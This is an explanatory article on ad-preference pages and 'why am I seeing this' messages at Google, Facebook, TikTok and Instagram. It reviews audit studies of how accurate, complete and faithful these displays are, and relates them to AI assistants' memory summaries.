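# What ad-preference pages and recommendation explanations teach about AI assistants that display their model of the user

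## What are preference pages and "why am I seeing this" messages?

A preference page is a settings page where an advertising or recommendation platform lists the interests and traits it has attributed to a person, usually with a way to remove wrong ones. Researchers often call it an ad preference manager. A "why am I seeing this" message, or item explanation, gives a reason why a person was shown a particular ad, post or video, and opens from a menu on that item. Google launched a preference page in 2009, Facebook added both features in 2014, and video and social apps have since added versions for posts and clips.

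Both displays mostly show inferred interests, which are traits or topics that a platform attributes to someone from behaviour or bought data, without the person having stated them. These interests are one part of the platform's user model, which is everything the system holds or computes about a person and uses to tailor what that person sees. Few people see more of the model than the page and the message show. Outsiders run audits to check how accurate and complete these displays are. They collect volunteers' data, buy ads, or run scripted accounts, and compare the results with what the platform displays.

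### From behaviour to an ad in three steps

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) divides how a Facebook ad reaches a user into three processes, and the division fits other ad platforms reasonably well.

In the first process, inference, the platform gathers raw data, such as the pages a person likes, visits to other websites, profile details and records from data brokers (firms that compile and sell personal information), and an algorithm turns the data into attributes. In the second, an advertiser selects an audience using those attributes and sets a bid and a goal for the campaign. Google (2009) was already offering advertisers categories such as "sports enthusiasts", and by the time of the Facebook study, that company's US menu listed more than 1,100 ready-made attributes. The third process is matching. Each time someone is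 eligible to see an ad, the platform runs an auction among the current campaigns to decide which ad appears.

In an invented example, Ruth, who has no children, spends an evening comparing prams online to buy one for a friend who is expecting a baby. Several of the shops' websites carry Facebook's tracking code, and from her visits Facebook's software infers that she is a new parent and is interested in family. (Andreou and colleagues found "New Parents" among the demographic categories Facebook offered advertisers, and "Family", "Motherhood" and "Parenting" among the interests.) A nappy brand asks Facebook to show its ad to people who have both attributes. When Ruth next opens the app, the brand outbids a bicycle shop and a bank, and its ad appears. She opens the menu on the ad and reads that the brand wants to reach people interested in family.

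That message describes part of the second step. It omits prams, which belong to the first step, and the reason the nappy brand beat the bicycle shop, which belongs to the third. It also omits the other attribute the brand selected, which would have startled her. If Ruth opens her preference page, she may find "Family", perhaps with "New Parents" beside it. The page shows the output of the first step but not which advertisers used it. Andreou and colleagues distinguish the page, which concerns the platform's decisions, from the message, which concerns the advertiser's. Neither of Facebook's displays covered the auction, whose outcome depends on every competing advertiser and on all the other users available at that moment.

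Andreou and colleagues collected 26,173 ads with their explanations from 35 volunteers and found that 76% of the explanations had two parts. The first stated a reason outright, and the second opened with "There may be other reasons" and mentioned age, gender and location. Ruth's message would probably continue with a line about women of roughly her age living near her, though the brand may or may not have asked to reach that group.

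Since that study, the second step has come to matter less and the third more. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes Advantage+, a set of tools introduced by Meta, Facebook's parent company, that find an audience without the advertiser naming any interests or demographics. The system relies on people's past purchases and browsing, and on how similar users reacted to ads. With these tools, the nappy brand could specify almost nothing, and Ruth would get the ad because people who browsed as she did went on to buy nappies. The process would not need the label "parent" at all.

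Meta changed its message in response to requests for more openness about how its machine learning models deliver ads. *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023) announced a version that includes topics summarising how a person's activity, on Meta's services and elsewhere, "may inform" those models. The models are hard to explain because, according to Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who work at Meta, the data that feed them are extremely complex and the connections they make are nonintuitive. Castleman and Korolova report that the activity section of the message comes from models similar to the ones that deliver the ads. Similar models may pick out the same reasons, but they are not guaranteed to.

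Recommendation systems follow the same steps as ad systems, but with no advertiser and with a ranking instead of an auction. Netflix estimates how likely a member is to enjoy a title from the member's viewing and ratings, the tastes of similar members, and facts about the title such as its genre and actors. As with ads, the explanation can show only one step of the process. Netflix's "because you watched" label points to a single title in the viewer's history, while Quartz reported that the matches also draw on what members with similar habits enjoyed. Instagram's short videos, called Reels, pass through several models at once, and Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* warns that the models and their inputs change frequently, so an explanation may be out of date within a few months.

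### A short history of the displays

Google launched its preference page in 2009. On 11 March of that year, Google's *Making ads more interesting* (2009) announced an Ads Preferences Manager, where people could view, delete or add the interest categories tied to their browser. In October 2011, *Increasing transparency and choice with ads on search and Gmail* (2011) introduced a "Why these ads" link on those two services and extended the manager to them, mainly so that people could block particular advertisers or switch personalisation off. Google's retrospective, *Greater transparency and control over your Google ad experience* (de Lurand Pierre-Paul, 2018), also dates the settings page to 2009 and the message to 2011. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019), a study of four such pages, incorrectly dates Google's page to 2011, the year of the extension.

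Facebook launched its preference page and ad explanations together. The AFP report *Facebook offers users control on ads viewed* (2014) says that on 12 June 2014 Facebook announced a tool, reachable from every ad, that would explain the ad and let people add or remove interests. In the same announcement, Facebook said it would start using people's activity on other websites and apps to target ads. Google had likewise introduced its page on the day it began targeting ads by browsing history. Both companies thus introduced these displays alongside a wider use of personal data, and reactions to Facebook's announcement were divided. Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum called the tool "a big step forward", while the privacy lawyer Bradley Shear advised people who value their privacy not to post personal information on Facebook at all.

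Facebook then revised the message several times. In *Why Am I Seeing This?*, Sethuraman (2019) announced that the message would include details about advertisers who upload lists of their customers' email addresses or phone numbers for Facebook to match to accounts. A few months later, Thulasi (2019) acknowledged that the message had highlighted only one or two reasons, and promised that it would show more of the interests and categories behind each ad and where that information came from. The 2023 revision added the machine learning material.

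Preference pages were never common in the industry. When Bashir and colleagues checked the websites of dozens of large advertising firms in the summer of 2017, they found working pages at four: Google, Facebook and the data brokers BlueKai (owned by Oracle) and eXelate (owned by Nielsen). Google let people add and remove topics, Facebook and eXelate let them remove interests, and BlueKai let them view the list or opt out altogether, but not edit it.

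The counterparts for recommendations came later, at least on social media. Sethuraman's 2019 announcement also introduced "Why am I seeing this post?", the first time Facebook had built information about ranking into the app. It listed general influences, such as how often a person interacts with a given friend or with videos as opposed to photos. Testers told the company during development that an explanation without controls was not enough, so the feature included shortcuts for unfollowing and for changing feed settings. TikTok followed in December 2022 with a "Why this video" panel. TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) lists four broad kinds of reason: the viewer's own interactions, accounts the viewer follows or might follow, recent posts in the region, and popular posts in the region. Had Ruth watched pram reviews there, the panel might have listed her viewing as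 a reason, but none of the four kinds covers a conclusion that she is a parent.

The newest displays are editable topic lists. Instagram launched one called "Your Algorithm" for Reels on 10 December 2025, then extended it to the Explore tab in April 2026 and to the whole app on 10 June 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape a person's recommendations, with fields for requesting more or less of each. Posts recommended because of a listed topic carry a label such as "From Running", so the preference page and the item explanation have partly merged. Search Engine Land noted that TikTok already had a similar tool, Manage Topics. Instagram's list does not cover advertising, and Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* pointed out that users cannot use it to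 request fewer ads.

This list differs in kind from the older ones. Facebook's ad page listed categories that advertisers could select, so an entry such as "Family" was itself part of the ad system. A language model's summary of someone's activity describes the system's picture of that person, so it can be wrong even where that picture is right.

Not all of these displays have lasted. Oracle states that the BlueKai registry is no longer available. Instagram's list was live across the app in June 2026, and Meta extended its ad message to Reels in April 2025. Google relaunched its settings page in 2018 and spread the "Why this ad?" message to almost all its partner sites and apps. The evidence for Google's displays dates from 2018 and for TikTok's from its 2022 announcement, and both companies may have changed them since.

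### Four tests of a display

Calling such a display "correct" can mean several things, so it is safer to give each a separate name. Bashir and colleagues use the word to mean that a listed interest matches the person. Andreou and colleagues, writing about messages, use it to mean that the listed attributes match those the advertiser chose.

Accuracy is the share of displayed inferences that are true of the person. Suppose Ruth's page lists cycling, cookery, new parents and family. She cycles and cooks, but she is not a parent and has no interest in family topics, so the page scores two out of four. The family entry is debatable because she did spend an evening looking at prams, and an inference can fairly reflect what someone did without describing her well.

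Completeness is the share of the information the system holds or used that the display reveals. If the platform holds forty attributes about Ruth and the page lists four, the page is 10% complete, even if all four are accurate. Andreou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of completeness for messages. Suppose the nappy brand targeted people who are both new parents and interested in family, or anyone on its customer list. A message that is complete for Ruth would name the two attributes she matched, while one that is complete for everybody would also mention the customer list. Ruth's message named only one of her two attributes. A regulator checking for discrimination, or enforcing a law that requires explanations, may need the full list, but a curious user would probably find it overwhelming. For short messages, the same researchers suggest choosing the rarest or most sensitive attribute.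 By rarity, Ruth's message seems to have named the wrong one, since interests in the "Family and relationships" group covered about 138 million Facebook users and the parent categories about 59 million.

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the result. Ruth's message is faithful in what it states, because the brand did select "Family". If it had named her home town instead, it would have been unfaithful even though she lives there, because the brand never set a location. Hedged wording is harder to classify. If a message says only that the advertiser "may" have wanted an attribute it never chose, Andreou and colleagues class the message as misleading rather than incorrect.

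A person corrects a displayed inference by editing, removing or contradicting it. The correction is effective if the system's output then changes as the person was led to expect. Facebook's help text for its "See less" control on ad topics, which Castleman and Korolova reproduce, says that "you won't get as many ads about that topic", but that some may still appear. For ordinary posts, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains that "Show less" only temporarily lowers the ranking of a post and others like it. Someone who expects either control to block content permanently will be disappointed, and how much the platform is at fault depends on what the screen led her to believe.

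A page or message can easily pass one of the four tests and fail another. If Ruth deletes "New Parents" from her page, the page becomes more accurate, but the nappy ads may continue because the brand switches to "Family" alone or because the matching model still has her evening of pram-browsing. A page that listed only "cycling" would be accurate but nearly empty. A message that read "because we think you are a new parent" would be faithful to the system's reasoning, even though Ruth is not a new parent. It might also be the most useful message, since it would show her which label to remove.

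AI assistants raise the same question because they too build a user model, largely from what people type to them, and some now display a memory summary. This is a written overview of what the assistant remembers about a user, which the user can review and edit. If Ruth asks an assistant to help her choose the pram and later finds that the summary describes her as a parent, she again has to find out whether it covers everything the system holds about her, whether that line shaped the answers she got, and whether deleting it will change the next ones.

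## How accurate were the displayed inferences?

Preference pages were usually right about a person's age and gender but much less reliable about interests. When people rated their listed interests one at a time, they found fewer than half clearly relevant. Yet in a 2018 survey of US Facebook users, most said their list as a whole described them at least somewhat accurately. Both findings can be true, because the researchers asked different questions about different lists.

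### Interests rated one at a time

Bashir and colleagues tested the contents of the four preference pages they had found working in 2017. They recruited 138 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 82 undergraduates at a university in Pakistan. Between January and May 2018, each participant installed a browser extension that copied their interests from Google, Facebook, BlueKai and eXelate.

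The extension then drew 20 of the person's interests at random and asked "Are you interested in X?" about each, with a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very". Pages that listed more interests supplied more of the 20, up to 12 per page. Nobody rated BlueKai's interests because that page displayed them as images, which the extension could not turn into questions on the spot.

Participants gave one of the top two ratings to 27% of the interests. If only those ratings count as relevant, 86–91% of participants found fewer than half of their sampled interests relevant. If the middle rating counts too, the figure falls to 52–56%, which is still a majority. Which threshold is fairer depends on the label. Someone with a middling interest in food probably fits the label "Food", but a middling rating for "Lawn Mowers" may only mean that the person owns one.

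Some entries in the Facebook lists were odd, such as "Steak sauce", "Laser lighting display" and "International Federation of Accountants". One of the ten most frequent Facebook interests was "Entre Rios Province", which is in Argentina, although all the participants came from the United States and Pakistan.

Facebook's lists were also long, averaging 524 interests. If the 27% applied to them, an average list would contain about 141 strong interests and 383 entries that the person rejected or felt lukewarm about. This is a rough estimate, because the 27% pools ratings from Google, Facebook and eXelate, and the limit of 12 kept Facebook's lists from filling the sample. But Bashir and colleagues report that no platform's interests were more relevant than the others', so the figure for Facebook alone may be close to 27%.

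A later study, *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), collected far more ratings. In it, 154 people in 25 countries rated the relevance of their listed interests from one to five stars, giving 45,310 ratings in total. The extension that collected the ratings hid which platform had listed each interest and included nonsense entries such as "Dmxpchtn qm 14" to detect random clicking.

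For comparison, the researchers gave each person a crude list of the 25 most common topics among the websites that person had visited in the previous two months. Participants rated these topics too, without knowing where they came from.

| Source of the interests | Interests per person (median) | Rated 4 or 5 stars | Rated 1 or 2 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67 | 42% | 38% |
| Google | 43 | 40% | 40% |
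| Facebook | 317 | 39% | 44% |
| Twitter | 230 | 37% | 48% |
| Browsing topics | 25 (fixed) | 47% | 34% |

The crude list did better than all four platforms, probably in part because its categories were broad. "Arts & Entertainment" is true of nearly everyone and gives an advertiser little information. Caravaca and colleagues found that interests with large audiences received higher ratings than niche ones, especially on Facebook and Twitter. A platform could therefore make its page more accurate just by listing broader interests.

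Longer lists also tended to be less accurate, because the number of irrelevant interests grew faster than the length of the list. Bashir and colleagues suspected that Facebook let its lists grow indefinitely while Google and eXelate removed old entries, but they had no data over time to confirm this.

The ratings in the later study are higher than the 27% in the earlier one, but this doesn't show that the platforms improved, because the two studies recruited different people and covered different platforms. Caravaca and colleagues also prioritized interests that had featured in a participant's recent ads, and participants rated those more highly than the rest.

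Some of the error may come from the inference process itself. Degeling and Nierhoff (2018), in a controlled test described by Bashir and colleagues, found that identical browsing histories could produce different interest profiles at BlueKai. The lists also change quickly. For *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to fetch 158 people's Google pages repeatedly for a week in late 2022. The median participant's list changed length 28 times. A rating study therefore measures the list only as it stood on one day, and a person who visits the page once sees the same kind of snapshot.

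### Whole lists rated at once

Hitlin and Rainie (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, reported a much more favourable result. In September 2018, they surveyed a representative sample of 963 adult Facebook users for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Each respondent opened their own preference page, most for the first time, and said how accurately the list represented them and their interests.

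Of all the users, 59% said the list was very or somewhat accurate and 27% said it was not very or not at all accurate. Another 11% had no list to judge. Among those who had one, the split was 67% to 31%. Most of the approval was mild: 46% of all users chose "somewhat accurately" and only 13% chose "very accurately". (It is a coincidence that 27% appears in both this survey and Bashir's study. In the survey it is the share of people who thought their list was wrong, and in the study it is the share of interests that people strongly shared.)

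The gap arises mainly because one study counted people and the other counted interests. Suppose Ruth's page lists 20 interests and eight of them fit her. She sees cycling and cookery, recognises herself, and answers "somewhat accurate". If every user had a list like hers and answered as she did, the survey would find that 100% of users considered their lists somewhat accurate, while a study of single interests would put accuracy at 40%. People judging a whole list are probably asking whether it resembles them, and a few accurate entries can be enough for them to say it does.

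The two studies also used different Facebook lists. Pew's respondents looked at a tab called "Your categories", where 61% of those with a list counted 20 entries or fewer. Bashir and colleagues collected "Your Interests", which averaged 524 entries. The shorter list included traits such as political leaning and may have been more accurate. It is hard to say how much of the gap in results comes from the question and how much from the list without item ratings of "Your categories" or whole-list ratings of "Your Interests".

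Hitlin and Rainie also asked users about two specific labels. Facebook had given 51% of users a political label, from very liberal to very conservative, and 73% of those users said it described their views very or somewhat accurately. Self-described moderates were the most likely to say their label was wrong, at 36%, compared with 20% of liberals and 25% of conservatives.

The other label was "multicultural affinity", which Facebook said it gave to people whose activity "aligns with" a culture. Of those with this label, 60% reported a strong affinity for the group named and 57% said they belonged to it. So single labels could be fairly accurate in this survey, at least when the label was broad and "somewhat" counted as a success.

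### Facts that could be checked

People can usually confirm whether a guess about their age is right, but their interests are partly a matter of opinion. In *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018) compared Google's displayed guesses with what 501 survey participants reported about themselves. The page showed two guesses for each trait, one for Google's own services and one for its ad network across the web.

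Depending on the trait and the source, Google was right about the 397 logged-in participants 65–74% of the time, wrong 5–16% of the time, and made no guess the rest of the time. When it did guess, it was right 80–93% of the time. Bashir and colleagues later cited 65–74% as the accuracy of Google's guesses, which is too low because it counts missing guesses as wrong.

The page showed logged-out users no guesses based on Google's services and few based on the wider web. Tschantz and colleagues concluded that Google was cautious about guessing but usually right when it did. Such caution makes the displayed guesses more accurate, but it may make the display less complete if the system still uses doubtful guesses without showing them.

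Newer studies found broadly similar accuracy. Reitinger and colleagues found that Google was right about gender for 95% of participants and about age for 89%, although it misclassified all four non-binary participants. Caravaca and colleagues found 94% for gender and 84% for age, but Google did much worse on traits that people are less likely to have entered when creating an account. It was right 73% of the time about parental status, which is the trait the platform got wrong for Ruth. It was right about home ownership 66% of the time, relationship status 62% and industry of employment 59%. Random guessing would have been right about home ownership about half the time, because the only options were owner and renter.

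Facebook was even more accurate on basic facts. In *Is Facebook's advertising data accurate enough for use in social science research?*, Grow, Perrotta and colleagues (2022) recruited survey respondents through ads aimed at people of a particular sex, age group and region, then asked respondents for the same three facts. This tested the categories that advertisers use, not the preference page. Answers from 137,224 respondents in eight countries matched Facebook's classification 98–99% of the time for sex and 91–98% for region.

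However, Facebook takes gender and age from what users enter themselves, and Tschantz and colleagues note that logged-in Google users may have supplied theirs too. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well either company infers things. Where Facebook had to infer more, the results could be very inaccurate. Grow and colleagues cite a set of US studies by Sances (2021) in which only about 23% of the people Facebook classified as Black described themselves as Black, and a study by Rosenzweig and colleagues (2020) in which education level matched for about 13% of respondents in Kenya. The US figure is far below Pew's 57% for group membership, though Pew's figure covers several groups and comes from a representative sample.

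An assistant's memory summary could contain both what a user typed and conclusions the assistant drew from it. Evidence from advertising suggests that the conclusions are more likely to be wrong.

### Data that platforms bought

Until October 2018, Facebook also let advertisers target people using attributes from data brokers, such as net worth and purchasing habits. Its preference page did not display these attributes, so for *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought ads that each targeted a single broker attribute. If someone saw one of these ads, Facebook had to have that attribute on file for them. A browser extension recorded the ads and asked the person whether the attribute was true.

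The 183 US participants judged 1,432 attributes and called about 40% of them "not at all accurate", including 56% of those about investments. Some participants had far more wrong attributes than others. The ratings are self-reports, but most people know whether they own investments, so low ratings there are harder to dismiss than a low rating for "Food" would be.

Buyers of such data also had doubts about it. In a survey by Lotame, a company that sells audience data, only a fifth of US marketers were very confident in the demographic data they bought, and about two-thirds were somewhat confident. *Marketers Have Mixed Confidence In Demographic Data* (Benes, 2018) reports these results and adds that some data brokers listed Benes, a self-described "millennial dude", as a married woman in her mid-50s with a master's degree.

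### Does a label have to be true?

The advertising industry can reasonably reply to these numbers that a label can be useful without being true of everyone who carries it. Advertisers want a group of people who are more likely than average to respond. Hitlin and Rainie note that someone who would never call themselves a liberal may still behave like people who do, and that this resemblance may matter more to an advertiser than how the person identifies. Google used resemblance to assign some labels, such as home ownership. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023) quotes Google's description of these labels, which it assigned when someone's activity was "similar to people who've told Google they're in this category".

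A made-up example shows how well this can work. If 5% of all users are new parents, and 27% of the people labelled "New Parents" are, a nappy brand that targets the label will reach more than five times as many new parents per thousand ads as one that targets everybody. The label is still wrong about 73% of the people who have it, including Ruth.

Whether the improvement is worth paying for is a separate question. *Researchers lift the curtain behind the 'black box' of data broker records* (2019), a press release from a professional society for operations research, reports that bought audience data is much more likely to pay off with expensive media such as video ads. This is plausible because a wasted video ad costs more than a wasted banner. None of the rating studies tested whether labelled audiences responded better than unlabelled ones, and Bashir and colleagues leave open whether targeted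 ads outperform untargeted ones. Low accuracy ratings therefore don't refute this part of the reply.

Bashir and colleagues anticipated another objection the industry could raise, that people misjudge their own interests and might not realise, for example, that they want a new car until they see an ad for one. To test this, they asked participants whether they had recently seen ads related to each interest and, if so, whether those ads had been relevant and useful. Participants generally did not find ads tied to low-rated interests useful, and their opinion of the ads rose with their rating of the interest. If they were poor judges of their interests, they should often have found ads useful even when they had rejected the interest.

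This evidence is decent but not conclusive. The same person answered both questions within minutes and may have wanted to be consistent, and the ads were only those the person happened to remember. Caravaca and colleagues offer a check that is less affected by the wish to be consistent. In 188 cases, an interest that a platform listed for a person also appeared among the topics of websites the person had recently visited. Participants rated these interests much higher than the platforms' other entries, so their ratings agreed fairly well with what they did online.

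Ratings of the interests used to target real ads further complicate the industry's reply. Caravaca and colleagues collected 1,477 ads whose explanations named an interest, and participants had rated those interests higher than their lists as a whole. On Facebook, 62% of the interests used in ads had four or five stars, compared with 39% of the whole list. On LinkedIn, the shares were 50% and 42%. On Twitter, 19% of the interests used in ads had only one or two stars, compared with 48% of the whole list. Sabir, Lafontaine and Das (2022) had noticed the same tendency on Facebook, though with only 102 interest-based ads shown to 37 people.

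Caravaca and colleagues conclude that the platforms can tell which interests are more relevant and don't pass this on to users. That may well be right, but advertisers' choices could explain some of the pattern, because advertisers tend to pick broad interests, which get better ratings anyway. On Facebook, the median interest used in an ad had an audience of 180 million people, compared with 50 million for all listed interests. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, the interests used in ads were more accurate than the page as a whole, and much of what a visitor found there seldom led to an ad.

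Even where the reply succeeds, it justifies using a label for targeting, not showing it to the person it describes. An advertiser who selects "New Parents" can treat the name as shorthand for a group that is more likely to buy baby products. But Ruth, who sees the same label on a page about herself, will read it as a claim that she has a child. The page could accurately say instead that people who browse as she does often buy baby products.

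## Did "why am I seeing this" messages give the real reasons?

Facebook's ad messages usually gave a real reason, but in tests they gave only one, often the less informative one. TikTok's video messages sometimes gave plainly false reasons. Most of this evidence comes from two audits, one in which researchers bought Facebook ads and one in which researchers ran test accounts on TikTok.

Both audits concern whether the messages gave the real reasons. To check the message on a bank's ad, for example, an outsider needs to know which people the bank asked Facebook to reach, and normally only the bank and Facebook know that.

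### Ads with known targeting

Andreou and colleagues got around this problem by buying ads themselves. Their volunteers installed a Chrome extension that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook and the messages explaining them. The researchers then aimed ads at those volunteers and compared the messages with the targeting criteria they had set.

The researchers took the criteria from the volunteers' preference pages, so they knew who had which attributes. The ads were bland suggestions to holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice. Each had unique wording so that the researchers could match every recorded message to its campaign.

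Such a small group was hard to reach. Campaigns often failed when fewer than 20 people were eligible, so the researchers couldn't simply target one volunteer. Instead, they uploaded contact lists of strangers, such as 10,000 public French mobile numbers, added the volunteers, and narrowed the audience with attributes. In most campaigns they also bid €25 per thousand views, while Facebook typically suggested €7–8.

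Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, yielding 254 messages from 14 people. The researchers recruited volunteers among their colleagues and families. This would seriously weaken an opinion survey, but it matters less here because one message that omits a known criterion is enough to show that the messages are not always complete. Claims about how Facebook chose which criterion to show are less certain because they depend on a pattern across a limited number of campaigns.

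The method also tests only the advertiser's choices. Facebook's terms allowed it to broaden an advertiser's criteria when it believed this would make a campaign more effective, so advertisers did not fully control who received their ads.

### One criterion per message

In 51 of the campaigns, the researchers targeted people with two particular attributes, and in another 28 they targeted people with three. The volunteers who received these ads had all the targeted attributes, but every message named just one. In the larger collection of ads that volunteers received during ordinary browsing, no message stated more than one attribute outright.

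The researchers then tried to work out how Facebook chose which attribute to name. The order in which they entered the attributes made no difference. When both attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, the message always named the one that more users had. For example, it named "Video games", with 915 million users, rather than "Photography", with 659 million.

Facebook picked the more common of the two attributes in all 23 campaigns that tested this rule. If it had picked at random, the chance of that result would have been about 1 in 8 million. Facebook's choice could still depend on some other property that correlates with how common an attribute is, and Andreou and colleagues write that the result suggests the rule but doesn't conclusively prove it.

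When the attributes were of different types, the type decided which one appeared. Facebook sorted its attributes into demographics (such as education or parenthood), interests, and behaviours (such as travel habits or the device someone uses). Advertisers could also upload a list of contacts to target. The 61 campaigns that mixed these types gave the following results.

| Criteria the researchers combined | Campaigns | Criterion in the message |
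|---|---|---|
| A demographic attribute with any other type | 16 | The demographic attribute |
| An interest with a behaviour, a contact list or both | 41 | The interest |
| A behaviour with a contact list | 4 | The contact list |

Behaviours therefore came last, although the bottom row is based on only four campaigns. Andreou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often considered behavioural attributes more sensitive than demographic ones. If so, Facebook's order tended to leave out the criterion people would most want to know about.

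It did not always work that way. The invented nappy ad targeted both "New Parents" and "Family", and the message Ruth read named "Family". Under the order in the table, Facebook would have named "New Parents", because that label is demographic, and Ruth would have learned about the wrong inference straight away.

Some criteria never appeared in the messages. Advertisers could exclude people with a given attribute, and the researchers did so in three campaigns, but the messages for those campaigns mentioned only the contact list. None of the messages that volunteers received from other advertisers mentioned an exclusion either.

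This gap matters because excluding people from an ad can be discriminatory. Andreou and colleagues cite an investigation in which the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude people by race from housing ads on Facebook, which is illegal in the United States. The excluded people receive neither the ad nor a message, and those who receive the ad can learn of the exclusion only if the message mentions it.

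Messages about outside data were vague too. An advertiser could select people by income level using a data broker's records, but the person who saw the ad learned only that the audience was "based on data provided by Acxiom", or by another broker. When an advertiser had uploaded contact details, the person could not tell from the message whether their email address or phone number had been matched.

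The messages did vary with the individual. In two campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had either of two interests and reached one volunteer with each. Each volunteer's message named the interest that volunteer had. The messages were also fairly stable. Of 65 ads that reached more than one volunteer, 61 gave everyone the same explanation, and the other four differed because the recipients had different attributes. When the same person saw an ad from the larger collection repeatedly, the explanation changed only 3% of the time, often because the person's location had changed. Advertisers can easily exploit a selection rule this regular.

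### Hiding a sensitive criterion behind a common one

Suppose a lender with very high rates wants to reach people in financial trouble without letting them know that's why they were chosen. It has Facebook show its ad only to people who have both the interest "Debt relief", which 3 million users have, and the interest "Cooking", which 600 million have. The numbers in this example are invented. Ruth cooks, and she recently spent several evenings reading about how to pay off a credit card.

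The message shows "Cooking" because it is the more common interest. Ruth reads that one reason she is seeing the ad is that the lender wants to reach people interested in cooking. She also reads that there may be other reasons, including that the lender wants to reach people aged 18 and older who live near her home town.

The lender can disguise its targeting this way and still reach most of its audience. If 80% of the people interested in debt relief are also interested in cooking, the ad can reach 2.4 million of the original 3 million. A second campaign with "Music" in place of "Cooking" would reach many of the others.

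The decoy has to be the right type of attribute for the criterion it hides. Andreou and colleagues suggest that an advertiser could add the attribute for everyone who uses Facebook on a mobile device, which covered 2 billion people. But Facebook classed device use as a behaviour, and according to their results, this decoy could hide only another behaviour. To hide an interest, the lender needs a more common interest or a demographic attribute.

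None of the sentences Ruth read is false. The lender did ask for people interested in cooking. There were other reasons too, and the lender may well have wanted to reach adults who live near her. Her interest in cooking also passes a reasonable test of causation, because without it she would not have been eligible for this campaign.

Ruth is misled because a reader can reasonably expect an answer to "why" to give the main reason. If a friend asks why she was late and she replies that her office is far away, the friend will assume that nothing more important happened, such as a crash. Ruth reads the lender's message the same way and takes cooking to be the main reason. The line about other reasons points her to age and location, which seem harmless. She has no cause to look for "Debt relief" on her preference page.

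Ruth had to match both criteria to see the ad, but "Debt relief" accounted for almost all of the narrowing of the audience. Adding it to "Cooking" cuts the audience from 600 million people to 2.4 million, while adding "Cooking" to "Debt relief" cuts it only from 3 million to 2.4 million.

In an extreme case, a message could be true and give no useful information. Andreou and colleagues imagine one that tells people they are seeing an ad because the advertiser targets people with Facebook accounts.

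### Incomplete, incorrect and misleading

The messages also included criteria that the researchers had never set. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, but every resulting message suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people in a particular place. The place was always where the volunteer was at the time, such as Saarbrücken or Paris.

Andreou and colleagues suspect that Facebook automatically filled in the person's location whenever an advertiser left that setting blank, and they don't believe the company meant to mislead anyone. Meta's later messages had the opposite problem. Castleman and Korolova found that most explanations for local ads did not mention location targeting.

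Andreou and colleagues classify such faulty explanations as incomplete, incorrect or misleading. In a talk about the study, they illustrated the terms with an advertiser who targets people interested in both koalas and kangaroos, and a user who likes koalas, kangaroos and wallabies. The row about koalas alone is an addition based on their definition.

| What the message states | Classification |
|---|---|
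| The advertiser wants people interested in koalas and kangaroos | Complete |
| The advertiser wants people interested in koalas | Incomplete |
| The advertiser wants people interested in wallabies | Incorrect |
| The advertiser may want people interested in wallabies | Misleading |

"Misleading" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday English. The lender's use of "Cooking" makes its message incomplete, which sounds like the mildest of the three faults, but it would probably mislead Ruth far more than a stray town name would. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a message does.

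According to the same talk, incomplete explanations are "not inherently bad" and can be preferable when a full list would be too long to read. Facebook could have kept its messages just as short and made them more informative by choosing a different attribute.

The researchers compare an attribute that 90% of users have with one that 1% have. The first leaves 90 of every 100 users as possible recipients, while the second leaves one. Both take the same space on the screen, but when the attributes were of the same type, Facebook's rule favoured the more common one.

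Choosing the rarest attribute would not always be right, since it might be trivial. The researchers also suggested choosing the most sensitive one, but people differ in what they find sensitive, so the platform would have to make another inference about each person to explain the earlier ones. It would also show the most private reason on a screen that someone else might see. A message could deal with both problems by giving a short answer first and a full list on request.

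These experiments tested Facebook's messages from before 2018, and in 2019 the company promised to show more reasons. If a message lists every interest an advertiser selected, the advertiser can no longer hide the others by adding a common one. The tests by Andreou and colleagues can't show how well Facebook has kept that promise, and listing the advertiser's criteria helps little when the platform uses its own models to choose the audience.

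### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

Recommended videos are harder to audit than ads because no outside buyer sets the criteria. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated test accounts on TikTok instead. They compared any explanations TikTok gave for recommended videos with what the accounts had done and with information about the videos. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), the audit compared accounts that liked, shared or followed with accounts that did not engage with videos.

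Mousavi and colleagues report that a large number of TikTok's explanations were incompatible with the accounts' behaviour. One account that had never commented on anything received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" on 34% of its recommended videos. TikTok did not hedge this with a "may", so the explanation was incorrect by the definitions Andreou and colleagues use. This is a worse fault than those they found in Facebook's ad messages.

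The audit could easily have missed other unfaithful explanations. The researchers knew what each account had done but not why TikTok's system chose each video, so they could prove a reason false only when it contradicted the account's history. If an account had liked some cooking videos and was then shown another with the reason "You liked similar videos", the reason would match the account's history even if those likes had not influenced the recommendation.

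TikTok's records of an account can also differ from the account's script. Mosnar and colleagues ran test accounts in early 2025, requested the data TikTok held on them, and found signs that the system may have ignored some likes and follows. Following did not seem to work on the web version even for ordinary accounts. Such errors could make a test account look less active than it was scripted to be, but they would not explain how an account with no comments acquired a history of commenting.

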